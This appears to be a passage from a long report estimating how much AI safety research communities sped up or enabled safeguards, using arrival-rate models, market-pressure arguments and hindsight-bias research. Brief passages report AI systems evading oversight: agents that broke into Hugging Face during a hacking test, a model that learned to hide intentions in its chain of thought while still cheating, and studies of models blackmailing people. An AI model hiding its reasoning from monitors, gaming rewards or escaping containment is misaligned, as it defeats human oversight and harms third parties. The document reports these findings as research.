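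Without the alignment community, academics would still have had most of what they needed. In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a sparse code on photographs of natural scenes and obtained patterns like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2021, Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied dictionary learning, a closely related technique, to language models. Their paper came two years before the double invention but did not start a rush of similar work, perhaps because few of its readers were looking for a way to inspect models for dangerous tendencies. Similarly, in the X-ray case, other people had the pictures but did not pursue them. A delay of one to three years seems plausible, although that is a guess.

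### The arrival-rate model

A simple model makes such guesses more consistent. Suppose that several groups could each invent a safeguard. Group i has an arrival rate rᵢ, which is its chance per year of inventing the safeguard if nobody has done so yet. (Strictly, the rate applies to short intervals, so a rate of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of success within a full year.) We assume for now that the rates are constant and that the groups work independently. If L is the sum of all the rates, the expected wait until somebody succeeds is 1/L years. Without group i, it is 1/(L − rᵢ) years. Judged in advance, the group's expected effect is therefore

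1/(L − rᵢ) − 1/L

Afterwards, when we know that group i came first, the calculation is different. At the moment of its success, the other groups had not yet succeeded. Because their rates are constant, the time they have already spent doesn't bring them any closer, and the expected further wait is

1/(L − rᵢ)

Here is an invented example with three groups whose rates add up to 1, so that somebody succeeds after one year on average.

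| Group | Rate per year | Expected delay without it, judged in advance | Expected further wait, given that it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.00 years | 2.00 years |
| B | 0.3 | 0.43 years | 1.43 years |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 years | 1.25 years |

The delay columns are consistent with each other. Group A has a 50% chance of coming first, in which case its absence would delay the invention by two years. Otherwise its absence changes nothing, so its expected effect in advance is 0.5 × 2 = 1 year.

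A funder deciding whether to support group C should use 0.25 years, while a historian who knows that C succeeded first should use 1.25. Using the historian's figure for the funding decision would overstate C's value as an investment by a factor of five. The historian's figures also differ much less between the groups, because each depends on how much longer the other groups would have taken. A weak group can therefore have a large but-for effect if it happens to succeed first when progress is slow.

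The delay could differ widely from the average. If A came first, there is a 50% chance that B or C would have succeeded within 1.4 years, but an 8% chance that both would have needed more than five.

In practice, we don't know the rates either, and people who put a single best guess into the formula will tend to underestimate the delay. Suppose the combined rate of A's rivals is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. A would beat slow rivals 83% of the time and fast ones only 36% of the time, so A's coming first raises the probability that the rivals were slow from 50% to 70%. (This assumes we know only who won, and not how long it took.) The expected wait is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1.11, or about 7.3 years, compared with the two years we would get from the average rate of 0.5.

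The assumption of independence also often fails, as it did with sparse autoencoders. If Anthropic had been working independently at a rate of 0.5 such results a year, the chance that it would publish within three weeks of the other group would have been only about 3%. Such a narrow gap suggests that both groups were close to finishing, most likely because they had started from the same ideas. Close finishes are evidence that a second group would have been quick once the shared ideas existed, but they provide little evidence about a world without those ideas.

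Groups can also share staff and funders. If A and B both depend on one foundation, removing it leaves only C. The expected wait then rises by four years, from one to five. Adding the separate effects of A and B would have given an increase of only 1.43 years.

Sometimes the dependence works in the opposite direction. Researchers avoid problems that a stronger group seems about to solve, so C's rate of 0.2 may be low because A is in the field. Without A, C might have put more people on the problem, in which case the formula overstates the delay. C's actual record is therefore only partial evidence of what its rate would have been without A.

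### How commercial pressure changes the rates

The rates also change over time. A company has little reason to build a misuse classifier before it has a product for people to misuse, but a strong reason soon afterwards. We can account for this by adding up the others' rate from the date of the invention to a later time t. If the total is H(t), the chance that they still haven't invented it by then is e^(−H(t)), and the expected wait is the area under that curve.

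For example, suppose (again with invented rates) that a university group invents a safeguard when everyone else's combined rate is 0.1 a year. If that rate never changed, we would expect to wait ten years for someone else to invent it. If companies launch products that need the safeguard two years later, and the rate jumps to 1, the expected wait falls to 2.6 years. If the products come after five years instead, it is 4.5 years. So academics who work far ahead of the market may bring a safeguard forward by several years, but later demand from the market limits how many.

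How strongly the market pushes depends on who suffers when the safeguard is missing.

| Who pays | Example of a failure | Pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A model ignores its instructions or reveals a client's data | Strong, because customers can leave |
| The company's reputation | A chatbot insults people in front of journalists | Strong once the product is public |
| Third parties | Criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers | Weak unless someone can trace the harm and make the company pay |
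| Everyone, in a rare catastrophe | A model helps someone to cause a pandemic, or escapes human control | Weakest, because the company bears only a small part of the cost |

Companies would surely have found a way to make models follow instructions. Without RLHF, they could have used instruction tuning, which trains a model on written examples of requests and good answers. Whether they would have prevented harm to third parties depends largely on the law, which is partly why online platforms already had classifiers for images of child sexual abuse. A company can neglect the risk of rare catastrophes for years without seeing any sign of a problem in its sales.

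A safeguard can change categories. Confining an AI agent to a sandbox once looked mainly like a precaution against distant dangers. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. After that, weak containment also threatened OpenAI's reputation and its relations with other businesses.

The length of the delay also depends on how widely a method's benefits spread. A company keeps most of the benefit when it fixes an embarrassing fault in its own chatbot, but a general theory of how to oversee systems more capable than people would help its competitors too. Economists call this kind of research a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it. So we should expect the longest delays for safeguards that protect people outside the company and rest on research anyone can use.

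### Checking the sorting against evidence

If commercial pressure explains most safeguards, companies in similar markets should have similar ones, whatever their founders believe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading companies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received grades in the D range.

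With only eight companies, there is no good way to separate the founders' influence from other explanations for the grades. People who worried about advanced AI helped to start all three of the leading companies, which gives some support to the view that founders matter. But Elon Musk had worried about it publicly for years before he founded xAI, and his company is in the lower group. The top three also earn much of their money from business customers, who ask about security before they sign a contract. And the graders give credit for practices that the alignment community promoted, such as frontier safety policies, so companies with close ties to that community were always likely to do well.

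The grades for individual subjects are more informative. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. This fits the lowest row of the table, where commercial pressure is weakest. It also suggests that safety-minded founders have not made up for the weak pressure, at least by the panel's demanding standards.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues offer another kind of test, which checks whether safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They gathered dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of those scores that explains the most variation between models. They treated this combination as each model's capability score and measured how closely it correlated with the models' scores on various safety tests.

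Several safety scores were strongly correlated with capability. More capable models gave answers people preferred, knew more about common moral judgements and did better on a popular test of truthfulness. Resistance to jailbreaks did not reliably rise with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were more dangerous, as one would expect.

If a safety score rises as models become more capable, ordinary progress might have improved it anyway, so a community that worked on it probably made less difference. If the score stays flat or gets worse, improving it takes deliberate work. By this test, misuse classifiers and training against jailbreaks look harder to replace than work on making models truthful.

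The inference has limits because the correlations come from models that companies released. Developers with enough money to build a more capable model can also afford more safety training, so part of a high correlation may be the result of safety work. This problem has grown since 2024. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and much better at refusing jailbreaks, but OpenAI trained it specifically to refuse them. Someone who saw only the two scores might attribute the improvement to capability alone.

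Low correlations don't settle the matter either, because a company may have strong commercial reasons to fix a problem that greater capability alone won't fix. *Safetywashing* shows which problems need deliberate effort, but we still need the table of who pays to judge whether a company would have made that effort without outside help.

### Does outside work only replace what companies would do?

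In September 2026, a writer in the effective altruism community, which funds much of the work on AI risk, extended the commercial argument. The writer imagined a company that spends money on safety until another dollar would no longer pay for itself in fewer incidents, happier customers and less trouble with governments. If outsiders then do some of the same work, the company spends less of its own money to reach that level, and the total amount of safety hardly changes.

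Let T be the amount of safety work that commercial interests support, x the amount of usable work that outsiders contribute, and s the share of x that replaces work the company would have done itself. The company then does T − sx, and the total is T + (1 − s)x. In an invented example where T is 100 researcher-years, x is 20 and s is 0.8, the outsiders do 20 researcher-years of work but add only 4 to the total, and they would add nothing if s were 1.

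On this account, the Hugging Face attack made substitution more likely by raising T. Companies saw that an agent's misbehaviour could cost them money and invite regulation, so they became more willing to pay for safeguards themselves. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work is consistent with this. Before the attack, companies would have done less of this work anyway, so outsiders' work replaced less of what companies would have done. The writer accepts that the effect probably did little to reduce the value of past funding, so the argument applies more to someone making grants now than to a historian studying university research in 2016.

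Visible failures also make governments and the public more aware of the risks, which leads to rules and treaties. Outside researchers who prevent small failures may therefore postpone this reaction. The writer prefers work that companies would not do and that leaves these warning signs visible, such as ambitious alignment research, methods for verifying treaties, and political advocacy. This approach depends on failures being large enough to change policy but small enough to recover from, which nobody can arrange in advance. The writer calls the model simplified and acknowledges that controlling AI systems well becomes very important once they might be able to take over.

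I think the formula treats safety work too much like a fixed list of tasks, because a new method can change how much safety a company wants to buy. If outside researchers halve the number of harmless requests a filter blocks, the company can use the filter in more products without annoying its customers, and may spend more on it. Then T rises with x, and the total can increase by more than the outsiders contributed.

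Another reply is that public methods are available to every company. A product team at OpenAI may build an excellent monitor and keep the details secret, while a university group that publishes a similar one also helps developers with less money or less interest in safety. For those developers, T may be so low that the outside work replaces almost nothing. But if a published method replaces work that ten companies would each have paid for, it saves them money without making anyone much safer.

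Companies may not notice a method even after it is published. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx used simultaneous discoveries to compare what happened to the same finding when it came from different places. They found that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made outside the places where companies in that field concentrate their research. A robustness paper from a university with few connections to the AI industry might therefore have less effect than it deserves.

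The last reply is that people who care about catastrophic risks may build a better safeguard than people whose job is to make incidents stop, even if both would start in the same year. The September argument also makes this point, and raises the concern that companies will cover up problems in ways that produce deceptive models. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought, it learned to hide them and kept cheating at its tasks. A team that only wanted fewer alarms could have counted this as a success. The researchers instead warned other developers against the practice, even though their employer had commercial reasons to want fewer alarms. A safeguard's quality may therefore depend more on who works at a company than on whether the work happens inside one.

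## Separating speedup from enablement

How much protection a counterfactual delay would have removed depends on when the delay fell as well as how long it lasted. A community might have brought a safeguard forward by five years without protecting anyone in that time, because no model was yet dangerous enough to need it. A six-month speedup might have protected more people if criminals were already using the models.

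### Three effects and their tests

A research community causes a speedup when it makes something happen earlier that would have happened anyway. To test for this, we estimate when others would have had an equivalent safeguard ready. If that date falls before models make the safeguard necessary, the community only caused a speedup.

Enablement means making something happen that would otherwise not have happened, or not in time to matter. The test is whether people would otherwise have lacked an equivalent safeguard while they needed one. One contribution can both speed up a safeguard and enable it, if the delay without that contribution would have started before the safeguard was needed and continued after the need began.

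A community can also change a safeguard's form. Without the community, an equivalent would have arrived at about the same time with another design, but the community's design came first and became standard. To show this, companies must have had another workable design to choose, and they must now find it hard to switch. Frontier safety policies may be an example. Without METR's idea of capability thresholds, companies might have settled on one fixed list of precautions for all large models. If lawmakers had then copied the list into statutes, replacing it could have taken years. A change of form can also make things worse, since a mediocre design that arrives early may keep out a better one.

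### When a delay costs protection

Let C again be the date when models reach the ability that makes a safeguard necessary, and S′ the date when the safeguard would have come into use without the community. Let E be the date when the need ends, perhaps because something better replaces the safeguard. If the real safeguard was ready before C, and the community's absence doesn't change C or E, the time without protection is

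min(S′, E) − C, or zero if S′ comes before C.

Suppose a university group invents a safeguard in January 2017 that companies could use at once, but models don't make it necessary until January 2023. If someone else would have invented it by January 2021, the group's absence delays it by four years but leaves nobody unprotected. If the other inventor would have taken until January 2025, the delay is eight years, and people are unprotected for two of them. If a better safeguard arrives in January 2024, they are unprotected for only one year, however late the original would have been.

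Measuring delay relative to capability would count all four years if the other inventor succeeded in 2021. By that measure, a safeguard ready six years early is better than one ready two years early, although both protect people equally well once the danger arrives.

Because S′ is uncertain, we should calculate the unprotected time for each plausible date and then average the results. The need begins in January 2023. If S′ is equally likely to be January 2021 or January 2025, the expected unprotected time is one year, the average of zero and two years. Using only the average date, January 2023, would wrongly give zero.

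### Slack and slowest steps

Companies can rarely use a safeguard as soon as someone invents it. A misuse classifier, for example, needs a training method, examples of misuse to learn from, and a language model good enough to judge a conversation. Companies can't deploy it until the last of these requirements is ready. The others have slack, which is how late they could be without delaying deployment. If a requirement with s years of slack comes d years late, and nothing else changes, deployment comes d − s years late, or on time if s is larger than d.

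The dates below are invented.

| Requirement | Ready in | Slack | Delay to deployment if it comes two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | January 2020 | 3 years | None |
| Examples of misuse | January 2022 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Good enough language model | January 2023 | None | 2 years |

A reader commenting on the blog post Haggstrom (2014), *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, gave an example with far more slack. Google's original method of ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was by then about a century old. The reader argued that the theorem could have come fifty years later without affecting Google, but not two hundred years later. The reader also doubted that anybody could know in advance which results could wait. That worry is fair for mathematics, where a theorem may first be used centuries later, but less serious for safeguards that companies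 already use, because we can list what they required.

When steps depend on each other, their delays add up and use the same slack. Suppose that the training method in the table rested on three papers, each building on the one before, and that each would have taken 18 months longer without academic ML safety. If we remove the papers one at a time, each delay fits within the three years of slack, so none of the papers seems to matter. If we remove the whole community, the method comes four and a half years late and deployment slips by 18 months. To estimate a community's effect, we therefore have to add up the delays along the whole chain before comparing them with the slack.

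### How an early speedup becomes enablement

If the date when dangerous systems arrive is fixed, a delay in early research can make a safeguard too late. Suppose that a safeguard needs two years of theory, then three years of experiments, then two years of engineering, and that dangerous systems will arrive in January 2026. Researchers who start in January 2018 finish in January 2025, with a year to spare. If they start two years later, they finish a year after the dangerous systems arrive. In 2020, the only visible loss would have been a two-year delay to some theory papers. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, similarly argues that doing that work early helped because later work could then start.

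Whether a late start causes a late finish depends on how quickly other people can catch up. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which models research whose difficulty nobody knows in advance. In the model, researchers solve a problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, D, on it. An extra dollar spent today leaves one dollar less to spend at the end. If the field would otherwise have solved the problem in year n, when it spends R(n) dollars a year, Cotton-Barratt concludes that the extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years.

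On this model, early work in a small field may save very little time. Suppose 100 academics work on a safeguard for six years, a total of 600 researcher-years, and the field later grows to 3,000 researchers. Without the academics, the larger field would do their share of the work in 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. This assumes that the early work doesn't affect other people's spending, but Cotton-Barratt says it could raise or lower it. Early results can attract newcomers to a field, or persuade other funders that it no longer needs their money.

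The model also assumes that 3,000 people can do in ten weeks what 100 people did in six years. This fails when each stage of a task has to finish before the next can begin, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. But in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord is less certain of this effect than of the others he describes, and notes that business examples seem to involve a couple of years at most. In the seven-year example above, extra staff could probably have shortened the experiments, but the deadline would still be a problem if they saved less than a year.

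Researchers also need to find the right approach, and extra staff may not help with that. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Only effort spent on good approaches can lead to success. If a community contributed the approach that worked, counting its researcher-years could greatly understate the delay its absence would have caused, because the larger field might have spent its first years on approaches that fail.

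Ord made an opposing argument for waiting in 2014. He wrote that we are nearsighted about distant threats, so early researchers may study the wrong danger or do work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He relied partly on a survey of experts, in which the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers who answered. Those dates seemed to leave 25 to 35 years.

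Some safeguards had to be ready much sooner. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity in 2026, twelve years after Ord wrote. The survey may still be right about human-level AI, but companies needed protection against AI-assisted hacking before that point. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for preferring earlier work, other things being equal, partly because we don't know when we will have to face each risk. For cybersecurity at least, that advice looks better in hindsight. The two positions are closer than they seem, since Ord also accepted that some early research would be worthwhile if it made the subject academically credible and so drew in more people.

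### Whether the research had to wait for capable models

Early research can't bring a safeguard forward if the research needs models that don't exist yet. One analyst tested how often this happens in a study posted online in 2026. The analyst took 521 AI safety papers and blog posts, dated 2019 to 2025, from three annual surveys of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far the central result of each depended on frontier models, leaving 44 unscored for lack of evidence.

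| Score | Meaning | Share of the 477 scored | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs no AI model | 12.4% | Formal definitions of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier are enough | 52.0% | A method of training models to resist unforeseen attacks |
| 3 | Better models help, but weaker ones also show the main result | 32.9% | Tests of whether models will blackmail people to reach a goal |
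| 4 | Needs a frontier model | 2.7% | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about written safety rules before it answers |

Dependence on capability varied widely between fields. In work on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% of contributions scored 3. Control and monitoring had the largest share of work that needed a frontier model (8.9%), probably because methods for supervising a treacherous model are hard to test on a model too weak to cheat. Of the 104 interpretability papers, 86.5% scored 1 or 2, as did all 43 theory papers. Influential work depended more on capability. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed a frontier model, and the median score was 3, compared with 2 for the whole sample.

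The analyst scored only ten contributions by hand. The language model gave the same score for five and was off by one level on the other five, always between 2 and 3. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so nobody has checked the study's main finding against human judgement. Even when the analyst reran 100 contributions with instructions that favoured finding dependence, only 5% scored 4. The split between 2 and 3 is less certain, because it shifted by about ten percentage points when the instructions changed.

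The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, where people have the best access to frontier models. Researchers who needed a model they couldn't get presumably chose another project, so their original ideas never became papers. Both gaps make dependence on frontier models look rarer than it is.

The results are less informative about research before capable models existed than they first seem. A score of 2 means that researchers could use models behind the frontier of their own time, and only the contributions that scored 1 clearly needed no model at all. The method of resisting unforeseen attacks, published in 2024, scored 2 partly because the researchers used Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chatbot that was then well behind the best. Nobody had a chatbot that good in 2016. But the researchers also tested their method on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, and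 academics could have done that part of the work much earlier.

The study is therefore good evidence that safety researchers could work a few years behind the frontier, but weak evidence that they could work before language models were useful. The change over time fits this reading. Before 2023, 88.0% of the contributions scored 1 or 2. The share fell to 61.3% in 2023, perhaps because good chatbots had given researchers something new to study, and has changed little since.

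The results do help us judge where slack is likely. In interpretability and theory, researchers rarely had to wait for the newest models, so the number of researchers more often limited progress, and removing them would cause a real delay. In evaluations, better models often made the work more convincing, and some tests had to wait for them, so a group that started earlier might have gained little. But the scores measure how much the work depended on models, not on people, and there might still have been only one group in the world willing to write a paper that needed no frontier model.

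### Is nearly all research only speedup?

Nick Bostrom argues that a discovery is worth only as much as having the information sooner. In the passage Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom grants that getting a solution even slightly earlier can be immensely valuable, most plausibly when people use it immediately. It can also be valuable as a basis for further work, but only if that work is important and urgent. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt assumes that without a given piece of research, a solution will usually still come, but later. His exception is a problem that matters only once, such as breaking a cipher to read a single message.

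Haggstrom mostly agrees but points out an odd consequence. Two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, on the same day. Suppose that they worked independently, that the second proof added nothing, and that anyone else would have needed ten more years. Then neither team's work sped up the proof, although together they brought it forward by a decade. The two groups behind sparse autoencoders were in a similar position.

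In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives a more general account of the value of bringing things forward. He represents humanity's future as a curve. Its height is how well things are going at each moment, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. An advancement shifts the curve earlier by a short time δt. This corresponds to a speedup in this report, but Ord uses "speed-up" for a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Let v₀ be the height of the curve today and v₁ its height at the end of humanity's future.

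- If the end date stays fixed, we skip a period at today's level and gain one at the final level, so the change in value is about (v₁ − v₀)δt.
- If the end also comes earlier by δt, we skip a period at today's level and gain nothing, so the change is about −v₀δt.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares advancing progress when this also brings the end date forward to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad, because if the final years are ten times as good as today's, advancing progress is worthwhile in expectation if the chance that the end date is fixed exceeds 10%.

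Developing safeguards sooner doesn't reduce exposure to dangerous models if those models arrive sooner by the same amount. Ord calls advancing some things relative to others "differential progress".

Ord also argues that a discovery usually can't improve the future permanently, because somebody else would have made it later. The exceptions are cases where the chance to act disappears, for example because society locks in certain values or loses something irreplaceable. He thinks it is hard for an advancement to be worth as much as preventing an existential catastrophe, because only the value of prevention grows with the length of humanity's future. He estimates that if humanity could otherwise expect to last a million years, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of surviving the near future by one in a million.

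Nearly all research probably only speeds up discovery, since someone would have found most results given unlimited time. But finding them might have taken a very long time. Clancy's figures for ordinary scientific ideas implied a better than even chance that nobody would publish a dropped idea within 20 years, and safeguards are usually needed sooner.

We can test the claim by adding a deadline to the arrival-rate model. Suppose again that a group invents a safeguard in January 2017 and that people need it from January 2023. If everyone else would have invented it at a constant combined rate of r per year, the chance that it would still be missing in January 2023 without the group is e^(−6r). The expected time without protection is that chance multiplied by the expected further wait of 1/r years, or e^(−6r)/r. The rates in the table are invented.

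| Others' combined rate per year | Expected delay | Chance that the safeguard is missing in January 2023 | Expected time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 55% | 5.5 years |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 17% | 7 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.2% | 1 day |

The expected delay in the top row is ten times the one in the bottom row, but the expected time without protection is about 2,000 times as long. At a rate of 1, the group's work was almost certainly only a speedup, while at a rate of 0.1 it was more likely enablement than speedup. Commercial pressure can shorten the gap once the need is obvious. If the rate rises from 0.1 to 1 in January 2023, there is still a 55% chance that the safeguard is missing at that point, but the expected time without it falls from 5.5 years to about seven months.

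A short gap may still do permanent damage. Suppose that models without the safeguard have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe from which nobody can recover. A two-year gap then creates a risk of about 2%, and inventing the safeguard later can't undo the catastrophe. So even if the group only sped up a technique that would have come anyway, it could have prevented a permanent loss. Companies also have the weakest commercial reasons to prevent such rare catastrophes, so the rate for these safeguards may stay low even after the need begins.

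## Correcting for hindsight with records and real disappearances

Every calculation with arrival rates depends on how soon other groups would have succeeded, and anyone who estimates this today already knows what happened. Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts judgement. Economists have studied cases in which researchers actually disappeared, and their results provide a rough check on estimates made without such data.

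### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it with students in Israel in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

In the first of three experiments, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true. Each group read a different outcome, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

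| Outcome of the war | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened. The increases averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses. Someone who reads a 2016 robustness paper knowing which of its ideas ended up in products may misjudge its contents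 in the same way.

Asking people to ignore what they know hardly helps. In the second experiment, 80 students answered as they thought they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the outcome. Those who had been given an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. This task most closely resembles ours, because we want to know what researchers could see before a safeguard existed.

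Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. So if a researcher says in an interview that everyone in 2016 could see where the field was going, we should look for something the researcher wrote in 2016.

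Later reviews found a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (1991) combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17, which Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. These results nearly agree, since a difference of 0.39 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 when the groups are of equal size. A difference of that size means that roughly 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't. Guilbault and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities.

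FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto found no significant difference in 2024, and Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original experiment replicates poorly. The failures are a good reason not to rely on the exact figures from 1975. They do less to undermine the general finding, which rests on many other studies with many different tasks.

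A modest bias can change an estimated delay considerably. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fair judge in 2016 would have given other groups a 34% chance of inventing a safeguard within four years. In the arrival-rate model, this implies a combined rate of about 0.10 per year and an expected wait of 9.6 years. If hindsight adds 11 points, the chance becomes 45% and the expected wait falls to 6.7 years. Knowing that the safeguard exists has shortened the judge's estimate by nearly three years. We can't correct for this by subtracting 11 points from every estimate, because the size of the bias varied so much from one case to another.

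### "Anyone would have done it" and "only they could have done it"

Hindsight makes a known outcome look likely, which can make the estimated delay too short or too long depending on how we describe the outcome. If we say that somebody invented misuse classifiers, the invention starts to look inevitable, as if anyone would have done it, and we underestimate the delay. If we say that a certain laboratory invented them, that laboratory's success starts to look inevitable and only its members seem capable of it, so we overestimate the delay. Fischhoff did not test this; it is an inference from his results on wars, riots and clinical cases.

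Slovic and Fischhoff described the first error in 1977, noting that observers sometimes dismiss a study as unnecessary because its results were highly predictable. They found that people who had been told the first result of an experiment were more confident that it would come out the same way again. Chen and colleagues repeated this work with 608 people and found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Patent examiners face a similar difficulty when they decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), includes patent evaluation among the practical problems in which other disciplines have found hindsight bias.

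The second error often starts with a good story. Roese and Vohs (2012) explain in *Hindsight Bias* that people tend to stop looking for causes once they have found a satisfying one, and that the first cause they think of is often somebody's deliberate act. A history of RLHF with three named researchers and a decisive experiment is easier to follow than one about cheaper computing, better language models and customers who wanted chatbots to follow instructions. The researchers are real causes in both histories, but the first history leaves out most of the reasons somebody else might have done the same thing.

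Contributors are also prone to the second error because they remember their own work best. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution*, studied this in discussion groups, college basketball teams and 37 married couples. Each spouse marked a point on a line from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband" to show who was responsible for various household activities. Across the five experiments, people recalled their own contributions more easily than other people's and claimed too much of the responsibility.

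Scientists also overestimate their share of the work on papers they co-write, according to *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* (Herz, Dan and colleagues, 2020). In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley predicted that over-claiming would grow with the number of authors, because a larger group leaves more of other people's work to overlook, and found that it did. A research community is much larger than a list of authors, so its members probably overlook even more. An alignment researcher will have read the blog posts that led to a monitoring method, but may never have heard of the engineers who made it efficient enough to run on every request.

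Adding up the claims exposes this bias only if they are claims about shares. Shares of a joint product can't add up to more than 100%, so if five authors claim 40% each, some of them must be wrong. But-for effects have no such limit. If a safeguard needed both a training method and a set of examples, and nobody else would have supplied either, each contributor can truthfully say the safeguard wouldn't exist without them. So when two communities each claim that a safeguard depended on them, we have to examine the claims separately. Asking people what the other community did can also help, since they have less reason to exaggerate that.

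### A procedure for correcting the estimate

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. Expertise isn't a dependable protection either. A 1991 review linked it to a smaller bias, but a 2004 review with more studies of expertise and a tighter definition found no relation. The procedure below therefore changes what judges read and write instead of relying on them to be careful.

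The first step is to collect documents written before the outcome, such as research agendas, grant applications, talks, theses and dated code. For RLHF, these would include what researchers wrote about human feedback before 2017. For each group that might have invented the safeguard, the judge should note whether its members had identified the problem, whether they had proposed a workable method, and whether they had the people and equipment to try it. Even a careful later history is a poor substitute for these documents. Meuer and Oeberst (2022) point to evidence that hindsight bias can appear in written work such as Wikipedia articles.

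Old documents also have faults. Grant applicants exaggerate what they are about to achieve, and companies rarely publish product plans. People also keep the papers of groups that succeeded, but a team that was six months behind may have lost its papers when somebody left and the university closed their account. If we find no trace of a rival, the less likely a trace was to survive, the less we should lower our estimate of the rivals' rate.

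In the second step, judges who don't know who succeeded estimate when each group would have a working safeguard. Each judge receives a file on every group, drawn from these documents, with the names removed and nothing dated after the chosen day. Some of the files should cover techniques that nobody managed to build. Otherwise, the judges can infer that each technique succeeded from being asked about it.

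For famous techniques, suitable judges will be hard to find, since most people who understand RLHF know where it came from. Researchers in a neighbouring field could help, at some cost in expertise. For obscure safeguards, we could borrow Fischhoff's design and tell half the judges that group A came first and the other half that group B did. The gap between their answers would show how much the winner's name influences them. (The organisers would have to explain the deception afterwards.)

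The third step is to write the strongest opposite history. Someone who believes a safeguard would have arrived within a year should describe how six years could have passed without it, and someone who believes it would have taken a decade should describe how a rival could have had it in months. Roese and Vohs report that when doctors in one study gave a reason why each of several competing diagnoses might be right, their hindsight bias shrank but did not disappear. They recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives, because people who have to produce ten find it difficult and may take the difficulty as a sign that things could not have gone differently.

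The opposite history needs a different outcome as well as a different cause. If we write only that the inventors succeeded because they had read a certain paper, we have explained the same outcome another way, and Roese and Vohs found that satisfying explanations can strengthen hindsight bias.

This step can also overcorrect. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts on world politics who had strong theories and liked firm explanations tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Many experts surprised themselves when the researchers encouraged them to imagine particular scenarios. But the more effort they put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them.

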